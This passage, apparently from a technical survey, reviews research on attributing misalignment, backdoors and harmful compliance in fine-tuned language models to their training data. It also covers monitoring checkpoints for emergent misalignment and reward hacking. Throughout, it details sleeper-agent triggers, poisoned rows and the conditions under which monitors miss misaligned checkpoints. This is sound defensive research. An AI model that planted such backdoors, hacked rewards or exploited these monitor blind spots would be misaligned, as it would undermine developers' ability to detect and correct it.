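Kowal and colleagues ran this test on Concept Influence, their method of scoring rows by how much they strengthen a direction in the model's activations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, which contained biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half the rows in each dataset were harmless. A judge model rated the fine-tuned models' answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

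Kowal and colleagues found that removing the highest-scoring rows substantially lowered the evil score on all four datasets, and that Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10–20% of rows could produce a more evil model than training on everything. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the selected rows. An auditor could do the same to make a faint effect visible, but the result shows what the rows can do on their own, which may be more than they did in the original run.

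They also filtered OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by people, of which 2–3% is toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of rows with the safest simple probe scores gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The evil score may be lower partly because the model trained on much less data.

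The evidence on planted triggers comes mostly from rankings. In Kowal and colleagues' test on a miniature sleeper agent, Concept Influence ranked the poisoned rows near the top. But half of the rows were poisoned, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.5 out of 1. The researchers did not retrain the model without the top-ranked rows.

Li and colleagues come closer to a retraining test. Their models produced the insult on more than 99% of prompts with the trigger after training on the poisoned mixture, but never after training on clean data. The mixture contained 250 poisoned rows, and on average fewer than one of RepT's 250 top-ranked rows was harmless. Removing those top-ranked rows would therefore leave the data almost entirely clean.

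### When all the examples are bad

In these experiments, a method can succeed just by distinguishing harmful rows from harmless ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), on 5,900 examples, all of them bad career advice. For each filter, they trained 12 models, varying the initial LoRA weights and the order of the data. They asked each model 44 questions, ten times each.

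| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| The 20% that WildGuard, a harmfulness classifier, rates most harmful | about 45% |
| The 20% that WildGuard rates least harmful | about 47% |

The examples clearly do not contribute equally, and the differences appear across the whole ranking. When the researchers trained on one tenth of the data at a time, the most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced about 20 points less. Part of this gap may reflect how well the models learned the task itself. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on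 the full dataset.

However, removing the 1,180 most influential examples did little to repair the model, which still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time when retrained without them. Training on only the least influential examples also produced a misaligned model. The scores are useful for ranking examples, but they do not identify a few that caused the misalignment.

Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples were more influential than others. They had a language model rate how wrong, harmful, subtle and confident each piece of advice was, and how vulnerable the user seemed. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate, and filtering by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than filtering by influence. An example's length and loss did not predict its influence very well either.

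The ranking also depends on the model. Scores computed on Qwen or Llama models were generally less effective than OLMo's own scores for filtering OLMo's data. On career and education advice, two models' rankings were sometimes negatively correlated. An auditor should therefore compute the scores on the model under audit, even if another model's scores are already available.

### How OLMo 2 learned to comply with harmful requests

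*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines a harmful behaviour that nobody planted. It compares two published checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, from before and after preference training with DPO. Both refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Adding the harmless formatting instruction "no more than 50 words" worked much like a trigger. The earlier checkpoint still refused, but the later one complied in 95 of 100 attempts.

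To find the cause, Goodfire built a direction for the behaviour and compared every preference pair with it:

1. It collected 150 harmful requests on which only the later checkpoint complied, and only when the request included a formatting instruction.
2. For each request, it ran both checkpoints' answers through the earlier checkpoint and averaged the activations over each answer. It then subtracted the average for the refusal from the average for the harmful answer.
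3. It averaged the 150 differences into one direction, which it calls a probe.
4. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, it subtracted the rejected answer's average activations from the preferred answer's in the same way.
5. It ranked the pairs by the cosine between this difference and the probe.

Before retraining, Goodfire checked the direction by adding it to the earlier checkpoint's activations. The model then complied more often with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but hardly more often with the same requests without one. This suggests that the direction captures both the compliance and the formatting condition that triggers it.

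In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. Many of the prompts included detailed instructions on tone and format. Goodfire then changed the data, repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint, and tested the resulting model on 120 requests taken from real conversations.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers | Cost |
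|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | No clear loss of ability |
| Switch the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% | Small drop in school mathematics |
| Remove every pair that involves any of four source models | 84% | No significant drop in school mathematics |

The percentages are relative to retraining on the unmodified data. Removing 30,000 pairs takes out about 8% of the dataset, but over a third of the harmful answers remain. The probe beat both an LLM judge and the gradient method LESS at this size, although both did better than the probe at the smallest size tested. The probe cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge.

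Switching the labels probably works better because it trains the model to refuse, whereas removing the data only stops training it to comply. The bad labels may come from how Ai2 built the dataset. For each prompt, several models from a pool of 20 wrote answers, GPT-4o graded them, and the answer with the highest grade became the preferred one. A grader that rewards following instructions may score a harmful answer of the right length higher than a refusal.

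The 84% figure is weaker evidence for attribution than the other two. If the 20 models contributed equally, removing any four would remove about 37% of the pairs. The ranking methods also picked different sets of four models, so the result does not show that four particular models were responsible.

Goodfire already knew what behaviour to look for. It also tried to find behaviours without using that knowledge, by clustering ordinary test prompts and preference pairs whose difference vectors point in similar directions. One cluster contained harmful requests that only the later checkpoint answered. Goodfire does not claim that the clusters alone would have revealed the role of the formatting instruction.

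### Predicting side effects before training

In later work, a Goodfire team tried to find such problems before preference training starts. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, analysed Dolci, the preference dataset for OLMo 3, which has about 260,000 pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify the concepts in each answer, then grouped the pairs by the concepts that appeared in either answer. Within each group, they measured whether a concept appeared more often in the preferred answers or in the rejected ones. The prediction is the difference

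Δ = average preference for the concept inside the group − average preference outside it

Suppose that, among requests for crime stories, refusals appear in 20% of preferred answers and 60% of rejected ones. The preference for refusal is then 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If it is −0.1 in the rest of the data, Δ is −0.4 − (−0.1) = −0.3, and the model should learn to refuse such requests less often. Subtracting the value for the rest of the data removes effects that apply everywhere, such as preferred answers being longer.

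To check the predictions, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after DPO. The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which groups pairs by the content of their prompts, had an R² of only 0.58. This version looks for behaviours tied to particular requests, many of which appear in only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs. The lower figure is more relevant to hidden behaviours, which are usually rare and specific.

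The predictions still identified changes that an evaluator would be unlikely to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a group of preference pairs about characters who relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish with the smell. The preferred answers contain the scene and the rejected ones are refusals, and after DPO the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. It also praised users for nonsensical physics theories, although its overall level of sycophancy barely changed. On sensitive topics it added more links, almost all of them invented.

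Fixing these behaviours was harder than finding them. Besides removing data, Bhalla and colleagues tried changing the reward from r to r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept and λ sets the penalty's size. In models with 7 to 70 billion weights, a version of this change restored refusals of harmful requests most consistently. The fix that worked best on average also reduced the narrower behaviours, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links.

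Removing the strange stories did not stop the model from learning to write them. Bhalla and colleagues then found a much larger group of similar stories in the data for the earlier supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that the model already had a tendency to write such stories, and that the remaining preference pairs were enough for DPO to strengthen it. An auditor who examined only the preference data would find relevant rows but not the whole cause. Google DeepMind similarly reports that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than later stages, but it does not extend this claim to other models.

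Tracing a behaviour across training stages requires an unusually complete training record. Ai2 (2026) notes that Goodfire's work relied on public access to the individual preferred and rejected answers, the intermediate checkpoints and the training recipes. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method because it is building it into a product.

### Removing the top examples rarely helped in OLMo 3

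In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to trace seven behaviours of OLMo 3 to its training data and succeeded with only one. The behaviours were using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting an alternative.

The researchers started from the OLMo 3 7B checkpoint taken after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. To save time, they trained a rank-64 LoRA on about 25,000 rows, a 1% sample of the supervised fine-tuning data. They scored each row for each habit with a probe, an LLM judge, an activation method and EK-FAC, which approximates influence functions. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of rows, retrained, and asked the new model 100 questions per habit.

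When 10% of the data was removed, none of the methods reliably beat random removal except on refusal, and removing 25% helped little more. One filter seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model also resembled the unfinished starting model on every other habit, so the reduction probably came from a bad training run. For the habit of presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also removed rows in stages using the judge's ranking, but the habit declined at about the same rate as with random removal.

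Only 50 of the training rows, about 0.2%, contain "valid" along with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Surprisingly, retraining without the 2,500 highest-scoring rows did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

Rosser and Lee got similar results from two further experiments. In the first, they trained a model on coding problems alone. It acquired every habit except refusal, although it used bold type and validated feelings less than the model trained on the full sample. In the second, they deleted the asterisks that mark bold type from the training rows, but the share of answers with bold type did not fall.

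The refusal results matched what attribution methods would predict. Removing the top-scoring rows reduced refusal, and training on coding problems alone did not produce it. When Rosser and Lee added the 25% of rows with the highest refusal scores to the coding problems, the model began refusing again. This test is useful because it shows that the rows can produce refusal in a model that otherwise lacks it.

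### The control experiment on mixed data

The scoring methods might have been at fault, so Rosser and Lee tested them on data with a known cause of misalignment. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and training on this mix made the model emergently misaligned. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 rows it ranked highest.

| Method of removal | Bad rows among those removed | Misaligned answers |
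|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True source labels | 6,000 | 0% |

Removing the data selected by EK-FAC lowered misalignment by 6.6 percentage points, while removing random data lowered it by 4.8 points. With about 800 answers per model, the 1.8-point difference is small enough to be chance. Without the random control, EK-FAC would have looked fairly successful.

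The activation method removed fewer bad rows than EK-FAC but left only half as much misalignment. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that bad examples differ in influence. Counting the bad rows a method finds is therefore a poor substitute for retraining. However, EK-FAC did well in their experiments, so its result here may reflect this set-up.

The control shows that at least three of the methods work when half of the data is bad and comes from a separate source, but not that they would find a weak influence spread over many ordinary rows. The judge's instructions, which were to ignore a row's topic and look for signs such as deference and hedging, may also have suited some habits better than others. They seem poorly suited to finding the source of bold type, for example.

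### An existing character or influence spread over all the data

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for why the filters failed. They favour the first, which is that mid-training had already given the model an assistant character with most of these habits, and that fine-tuning made the model adopt this character more consistently, as almost any assistant-like data would. The second is that fine-tuning did teach the habits, but every row contributed a little, perhaps through cues as hard to see as those in subliminal learning.

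The result with coding problems fits both explanations, because coding answers could either bring out an existing character or carry faint traces of each habit. Tests of the starting model are more informative. Rosser and Lee took answers in which the finished OLMo 3 showed a habit, cut them off just before the habit appeared, and had the starting model continue them. For most habits, the starting model continued in the same way. Influence spread over the fine-tuning rows cannot explain this, because the starting model had not yet undergone any supervised fine-tuning.

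Ai2's mid-training data makes the first explanation plausible, since it included instructions, reasoning and an earlier dataset that supplied part of the fine-tuning data. Kowal and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their OpenAssistant experiment by choosing Qwen2. The newer Qwen2.5 already followed instructions well before fine-tuning, so it would have been hard to tell what the data added.

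The model's existing character does not explain all the results. The continuation test suggested that fine-tuning had taught the model to validate feelings, yet filtering did not remove the habit. Rosser and Lee also repeated part of the experiment starting from a version of OLMo 3 without mid-training, which could hardly act as an assistant. Filtering worked somewhat better there, especially for validating feelings, but the models with less of a habit were often worse assistants too. Influence spread over many rows, or a bundle of habits that the model learns together, remains a reasonable explanation for the validation result.

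Training the same starting model on answers written by different models would help separate the two explanations. If the habits change depending on which model wrote the answers, they must come from the training data. If they stay the same, they probably come from the starting model.

The reduced set-up limits how far the result extends. Training a rank-64 LoRA on 1% of the data produced a weak assistant. It gave a usable, in-role answer 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the starting model and 98% for the published OLMo 3. Some of the measured change in each habit therefore came from the model learning to stay on task, which any training row could help with. Full fine-tuning on all the data might teach more habits through identifiable rows.

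Replies to the post supported the result and questioned parts of it. One reader saw the same pattern in phantom transfer, where traits also survive filtering, and suspected that features that bring out a particular character are spread across the text. One of the post's authors replied that the cause might instead be a slight slant in every example, which an expert on the subject could notice.

Another reader used Claude to attempt a quick replication of the experiment on bold type and got a different result, in which removing the bold type from the right rows did reduce it in the answers. The starting model also used bold type in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the post. The reader warned that the replication might contain errors and might have used different questions. Until someone repeats the experiment carefully, the result on bold type is weaker evidence than the failures on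 the other habits.

### When there are examples to name

Attribution worked best when a behaviour came from a distinct group of rows that the rest of the data did not support. Financial advice in the mixed dataset met this condition, and so did refusal in OLMo 3. The preference pairs in OLMo 2 met it less completely, since removing 30,000 of them left part of the behaviour in place. An auditor can check for the condition before paying for a full attribution:

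1. Test the starting model with a nudge, such as the opening words of an answer. If it already shows the behaviour, the run may only have made it more common.
2. Train a copy on a part of the data that has nothing to do with the behaviour. If the behaviour appears anyway, there is probably no small set of rows to find.
3. If neither happens, rank the rows, remove the top ones, and compare the result with several random removals.
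4. Add the removed rows to the unrelated data and see whether the behaviour returns.

A backdoor with an arbitrary trigger should usually pass the first two checks, because a model is unlikely to link a random string to a particular reply unless some training rows connect them. Planted backdoors are therefore easier to attribute than an assistant's broad habits. A hidden objective may be harder to trace if it builds on a character the starting model already had.

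Removing harmless rows can also eliminate a backdoor, so an auditor who relies on retraining alone could blame the wrong data. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with German answers, removing the clean rows would eliminate the backdoor just as removing the poisoned rows would.

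## Monitoring checkpoints while training is under way

Checkpoints can help sooner than removing data and retraining, which can help explain a behaviour once someone has found it. A trainer who sees a model going wrong at step 60 can stop the run, test the model, and go back to the checkpoint saved at step 50.

The most direct check is a full behavioural test of every checkpoint, but this is expensive because a model has to write dozens of answers each time and a second model has to judge them. A cheaper routine has three steps:

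1. Save a checkpoint at fixed intervals, for example every ten updates.
2. Run the same neutral prompts through each checkpoint and take a quick measurement, usually of its activations.
3. Run the behavioural test only when the measurement passes a threshold.

The prompts must stay the same throughout the run, because a change of prompts could look like a change in the model.

### How trait-space monitoring works

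Nghiem and colleagues built such a monitor for emergent misalignment. It follows seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and paired each prompt with the same 30 questions. The measurement then works as follows:

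1. Before fine-tuning, run the 300 combinations for a trait through the starting model. Record the residual stream at the last token of the input, at one chosen layer.
2. Subtract the average of the 150 discouraging cases from the average of the 150 encouraging ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the trait's direction, dₜ.
3. Run 115 neutral prompts through the starting model and average their activations at the same layer and position. Call the average h₀.
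4. Do the same at each checkpoint k to get hₖ, and compute the drift along each trait:

driftₜ = dₜ · (hₖ − h₀) / ‖h₀‖

Dividing by the length of h₀ puts different models on a common scale. Among the four models in the main experiment, these lengths differed by a factor of about 80.

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, with h₀ = (3, 4), which has length 5. Let the harmlessness direction be (1, 0) and the power-seeking direction be (−0.6, 0.8). If a checkpoint's average is (2, 5), the change from h₀ is (−1, 1). The drift is −1/5 = −0.20 along harmlessness and (0.6 + 0.8)/5 = 0.28 along power-seeking. With all seven traits, the checkpoint's drift vector consists of seven such numbers.

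Someone still has to decide which drift vectors are dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model three times on each of four datasets and measured drift and behaviour at every checkpoint. The four datasets were insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture with some compliant answers to harmful requests. The researchers then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the share of misaligned answers from the drift vector.

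The behavioural test has 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o judges the answers. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned, which means at least five of the 72 if the judge can score them all. The monitor flags a checkpoint when the predicted rate is above 6%.

The directions come only from the starting model, as they do when an auditor uses projection differences to score data before training. Monitoring requires labelled runs of the same model but no access to the training data.

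### The test on new datasets

For the main test, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models, which have 7 to 9 billion weights, on three datasets that the random forest had not been trained on. The datasets contained risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and the number sequences that did not misalign any of the four models. The 36 runs produced 468 checkpoints, and nearly half of them were dangerous.

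| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Drift along one "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| LoRA weight change, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Drift along seven directions found from the activation changes | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Size of the average activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
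| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Total LoRA weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

Training loss and total weight change did worst, probably because both mainly reflect how much a model has learned. The persona direction caught almost as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven traits did, but it also flagged a quarter of the safe ones.

The choice of traits matters more than their number. Seven directions for concepts such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. Using only three of the original traits (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility) gave the same decisions as using all seven.

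The result also depends on using a random forest. Gradient boosting, which also combines decision trees, missed 2.3% of the dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of the safe ones. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression, missed 16.6% and flagged 21.1%. The random forest had not clearly outperformed gradient boosting on the calibration data, so a company following the same procedure could easily have chosen gradient boosting and had several times as many false alarms.

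None of the 12 runs that stayed safe to the end raised a false alarm, but this is limited evidence. Zero in 12 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 22%, and all 12 runs used the number sequences, which hardly changed the models' activations.

### Matched benign and dangerous runs

A second experiment used harmless runs that are harder to distinguish from dangerous ones. Nghiem and colleagues took prompts about extreme sports whose original answers endorse reckless behaviour, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each. They trained each of the four models three times on the reckless answers and three times on the safe ones. The two runs in each pair used the same prompts and training settings.

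Training on the reckless answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model, while the rate never averaged more than 0.5% with the safe answers. The safe answers still changed the activations considerably. In Llama, they produced a drift vector 72% as long as the reckless answers did, so an alarm based only on the amount of drift could easily have failed to distinguish the two. The random forest also uses the drift's direction, and the misalignment rate it predicted for the safe runs was only 21% of the rate it predicted for the reckless ones.

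Across these 24 runs, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. All six misses had true rates between 6% and 8.4%, close to the threshold. In Qwen, the model with the weakest effect, the monitor missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

### What loss and weight changes can still reveal

Within a single run, training loss gives some information about misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that, for a given model and dataset, misalignment mostly rose as training loss fell. They also trained on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for one that learned the data equally well but kept the model better aligned. None of them did this by a meaningful margin.

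This is compatible with the poor result for loss in the table, because the loss also falls on harmless data and its typical values differ between datasets. A trainer who already suspects the data could use the loss to decide when to run the next behavioural test, but it would be of little use for finding which of many runs is bad.

Sudden changes in the weights looked more promising for a while. Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that a model's LoRA weights changed direction sharply around the time it became misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues looked for the same sign in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. At each step t, they computed the cosine between the weight change from t back to t − 5 and the change from t forward to t + 5. A cosine of −1 means the weights are moving in a straight line, and +1 means they have reversed direction.

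In one experiment, a model was trained on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The cosine spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers, and no similar spike appeared in the later phases. Gradient size was no better as a sign that misalignment had begun. This evidence comes mainly from one model and one dataset, but it is enough reason not to rely on a sharp turn in the weights as the only alarm.

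Rao and colleagues also found that differences in answer length can make behavioural tests of checkpoints misleading. The misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice, and then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again. Anyone comparing checkpoints should therefore check whether the training answers differ in length or format before concluding that the model's values have changed.

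### The alarm usually comes with the behaviour

A monitor would be most useful if it warned of misbehaviour before it began. In the main test, 24 of the 36 runs became dangerous. The monitor's first alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with the earliest alarm 20 steps ahead and the latest ten steps behind. Llama did best, with an average lead of ten steps, or one checkpoint, on risky financial advice.

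This is roughly what we should expect from the design, because Nghiem and colleagues fitted the random forest to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint. A monitor trained to predict the rate 20 or 30 steps later might give more warning, but they did not test one.

The timing is also imprecise. Checkpoints are ten steps apart, so an alarm at the same checkpoint as the apparent start of the danger could still be several steps early or late. One extra misaligned answer out of 72 changes the measured rate by 1.4 percentage points, so chance can shift the apparent start by a checkpoint. All five false alarms came in runs that later crossed the threshold, and some may have been correct before the behavioural test could show it.

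The monitor is therefore mainly useful as a low-compute screen. The behavioural test has the model write 72 answers of up to 600 tokens, each of which takes two calls to the judge, while the monitor only processes 115 prompts. When the monitor fires, the trainer can run the full test and, if the result is bad, go back to an earlier checkpoint.

The monitor reduces testing only after it has been calibrated, which for one model required the full behavioural test on 156 checkpoints (13 from each of 12 runs). A team that plans fewer than about a dozen similar runs would do better to test every checkpoint directly. A company that fine-tunes the same model for hundreds of customers could quickly save more tests than calibration required.

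### Where the monitor fails

The monitor's error rates hold only for runs that resemble the calibration runs. Nghiem and colleagues changed the conditions in several ways:

| Condition | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, with the monitor and threshold from LoRA runs | 21.7% | 0% |
| No harmful advice in the calibration data | 7.6% | 5.3% |
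| No harmful advice or extreme sports in the calibration data | 68.0% | 0% |
| A 14-billion-weight Qwen model, with a monitor from the smaller models | 100% | 0% |
| The same Qwen model, with its own calibration runs | 16.4% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning that starts from a misaligned model | 100% | 0% |

Under full fine-tuning, the drift vectors still ranked the checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.931, but the predicted misalignment rates were too low. Drift builds up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levels off within ten steps with full fine-tuning. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% cut the miss rate to 8.9%, but the researchers chose that threshold using the test results, which a real auditor would not have.

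The 68% miss rate shows how much the monitor depends on having dangerous checkpoints in its calibration data. Without the runs on harmful advice and extreme sports, the calibration data for Llama contained three dangerous checkpoints, and the data for Qwen and Gemma contained none. The monitor then missed every dangerous checkpoint in all three models. Mistral's calibration data still had 65 dangerous checkpoints, from insecure code and compliance with harmful requests, and its monitor missed only 1.9%. A random forest averages values from its training data, so it cannot predict a misalignment rate above the highest rate in that data. To calibrate the monitor, a company therefore has to deliberately misalign copies of its own model.

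The monitor probably failed on misaligned starting models because drift measures the distance from the starting model, so a model that is already misaligned begins with a drift of zero. Recalibration did not solve the problem, because the monitor then flagged every checkpoint, safe or not, at alarm thresholds of up to 15%. An auditor should test the starting model's behaviour before relying on any measure of change.

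Long runs caused a different error because activations can keep drifting for hundreds of steps even on harmless data. An alarm based on the main direction of drift flagged about 69% of the checkpoints in harmless runs of 626 steps. Giving the alarm the step number as an input and adding a long harmless run to its calibration data eliminated these false alarms in three models and reduced them to 2.8% in the fourth. The revised alarm still caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice.

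Nghiem and colleagues did not test the monitor on backdoors, and it would probably miss most of them because its 115 prompts would not normally contain the trigger. An auditor who has found a possible trigger in the training data could add it to half of the prompts and compare the two halves at each checkpoint, but this would be a different monitor and would need its own calibration.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

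If a model learns its task before it becomes misaligned, the trainer can keep an earlier checkpoint and lose little. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested this on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and a control version on secure code, in most cases with two random seeds. Each version then completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions. They counted a model as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

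Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion weights. Three others did so with one seed. For each of these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the control, and measured how much of its final skill at writing insecure code the model had by then.

| Run | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of the task learned |
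|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint, and in five of the seven runs they had learned at least 90%. But the last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36, and for Qwen3-235B it moved from step 24 to step 12 when only the seed changed. A trainer therefore can't choose a safe number of steps in advance and has to test the checkpoints of each run.

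The 93% is also somewhat optimistic for a live run. Schreiber and Goldstein searched backwards from the end with every result in hand, but a trainer has to decide without seeing later results. Their criterion for safety was the absence of a significant difference, which can also occur when an effect is too small for the test to detect.

Early stopping worked much less well on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and the last safe checkpoint came, on average, after 38.6% of the total fall in training loss. No run reached 90% before becoming misaligned. Progress was measured differently for code, so the two averages are not directly comparable, but most of the last safe checkpoints were within the first four of 40 steps. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between reckless medical advice and test questions about harm and safety. Some of what the test counts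 as misalignment may just be the model doing the task it was trained on.

Trait-space monitoring performs best on financial advice and misinformation, which resemble the medical data more than they resemble the code data. An accurate alarm on such data may therefore come when the model has learned only part of its task. If so, replacing the data would make more sense than looking for a good point to stop training.

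An early checkpoint can also have a problem that ordinary tests miss. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out misalignment, such as an instruction to be evil. Under the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the version trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained version, so stopping early seems to have prevented most of the damage. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B had passed the ordinary test, but under three such prompts it gave 43–48% misaligned answers, close to the fully trained version's 52–53% and far above the 21–27% of the version trained on secure code.

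Customers who fine-tune a closed model through an online service often get no intermediate checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, so a better one may exist.

### Following reinforcement-learning runs

Trait-space monitoring has been tested only on supervised fine-tuning. The closest equivalent for reinforcement learning is *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which followed a small Qwen model through 13 checkpoints of training on mathematics problems. The team trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all the checkpoints together, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout. Training a new autoencoder for each checkpoint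 would have put the features in a different order each time. A feature's drift is its average activation at the end minus its average at the start.

Only about ten features changed substantially, and the ones that grew stronger mostly represented formatting, such as the breaks between reasoning steps. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. When Du and colleagues added these features to the starting model's activations, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored.

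An auditor can use this as an example of what a harmless run looks like. A monitor that flags any early change in activations would mostly detect a model learning to format its answers. Du and colleagues did not test for misalignment. Their method needs all the checkpoints before it can start, so it is better suited to a review after training than to live monitoring.

In reinforcement learning, measuring how far the model has moved can also miss reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a model can exploit its reward through a small change, such as a sycophantic tone, that barely affects the penalty for moving away from the starting model. It describes a proposed alternative, the Cluster Separation Index, which looks for answers whose internal representations are extreme outliers. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via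 Internal Activations* (2026) detects reward hacking from activations while a model is writing an answer. The method tracks changes within an answer rather than across a training run, though a trainer could run such a detector at successive checkpoints.

A model's responses during training are another source of evidence, if the trainer keeps them. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two runs, with 6,400 recorded games in total, in which a model learned to play the board game Diplomacy. They passed a sample of the transcripts through a different model with a public sparse autoencoder and looked for features that became more or less common during training. They then grouped related features into hypotheses about what was changing. Separately, they had a language model summarise the games and propose its own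 hypotheses.

The analysis did not require access to the trained model's weights. It found bugs in the game environment and a form of reward hacking in which the model extended rewarded behaviour to similar actions that earned nothing. It also found that the model increasingly played as Napoleon, using royal titles.

To check the hypotheses, Yan and colleagues gave a judge model one excerpt from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. Of the 29 hypotheses from grouped features, 26 made the judge significantly more accurate, compared with three of the 14 from the summaries. Yet three developers of the game environment had rated the hypotheses from the summaries most helpful. A trainer who relies on written summaries of a run should therefore test them on new transcripts before acting on them.

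## Comparing activations and outputs before and after fine-tuning

An auditor without checkpoints or transcripts can still run the same text through the starting and final models and compare the results. Choosing the text is difficult because an auditor who doesn't know what the model learned can't write prompts about it. This is less of a problem for narrow fine-tuning runs, because the change often shows up even on text unrelated to the training data.

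### Why unrelated text carries a trace

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on 40,000 documents about baking cakes. Words such as "oven" and "butter" are more common in these documents than in ordinary text, so every batch trains the model to give them higher probability. The model could learn to do this only when the text is about baking, but raising their probability slightly in all text is simpler and also lowers the loss. Because every document in the dataset is about baking, training doesn't correct this bias, and it carries over to news articles and jokes.

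*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly this explanation and introduces the activation difference lens, a way to read the trace.

### The activation difference lens

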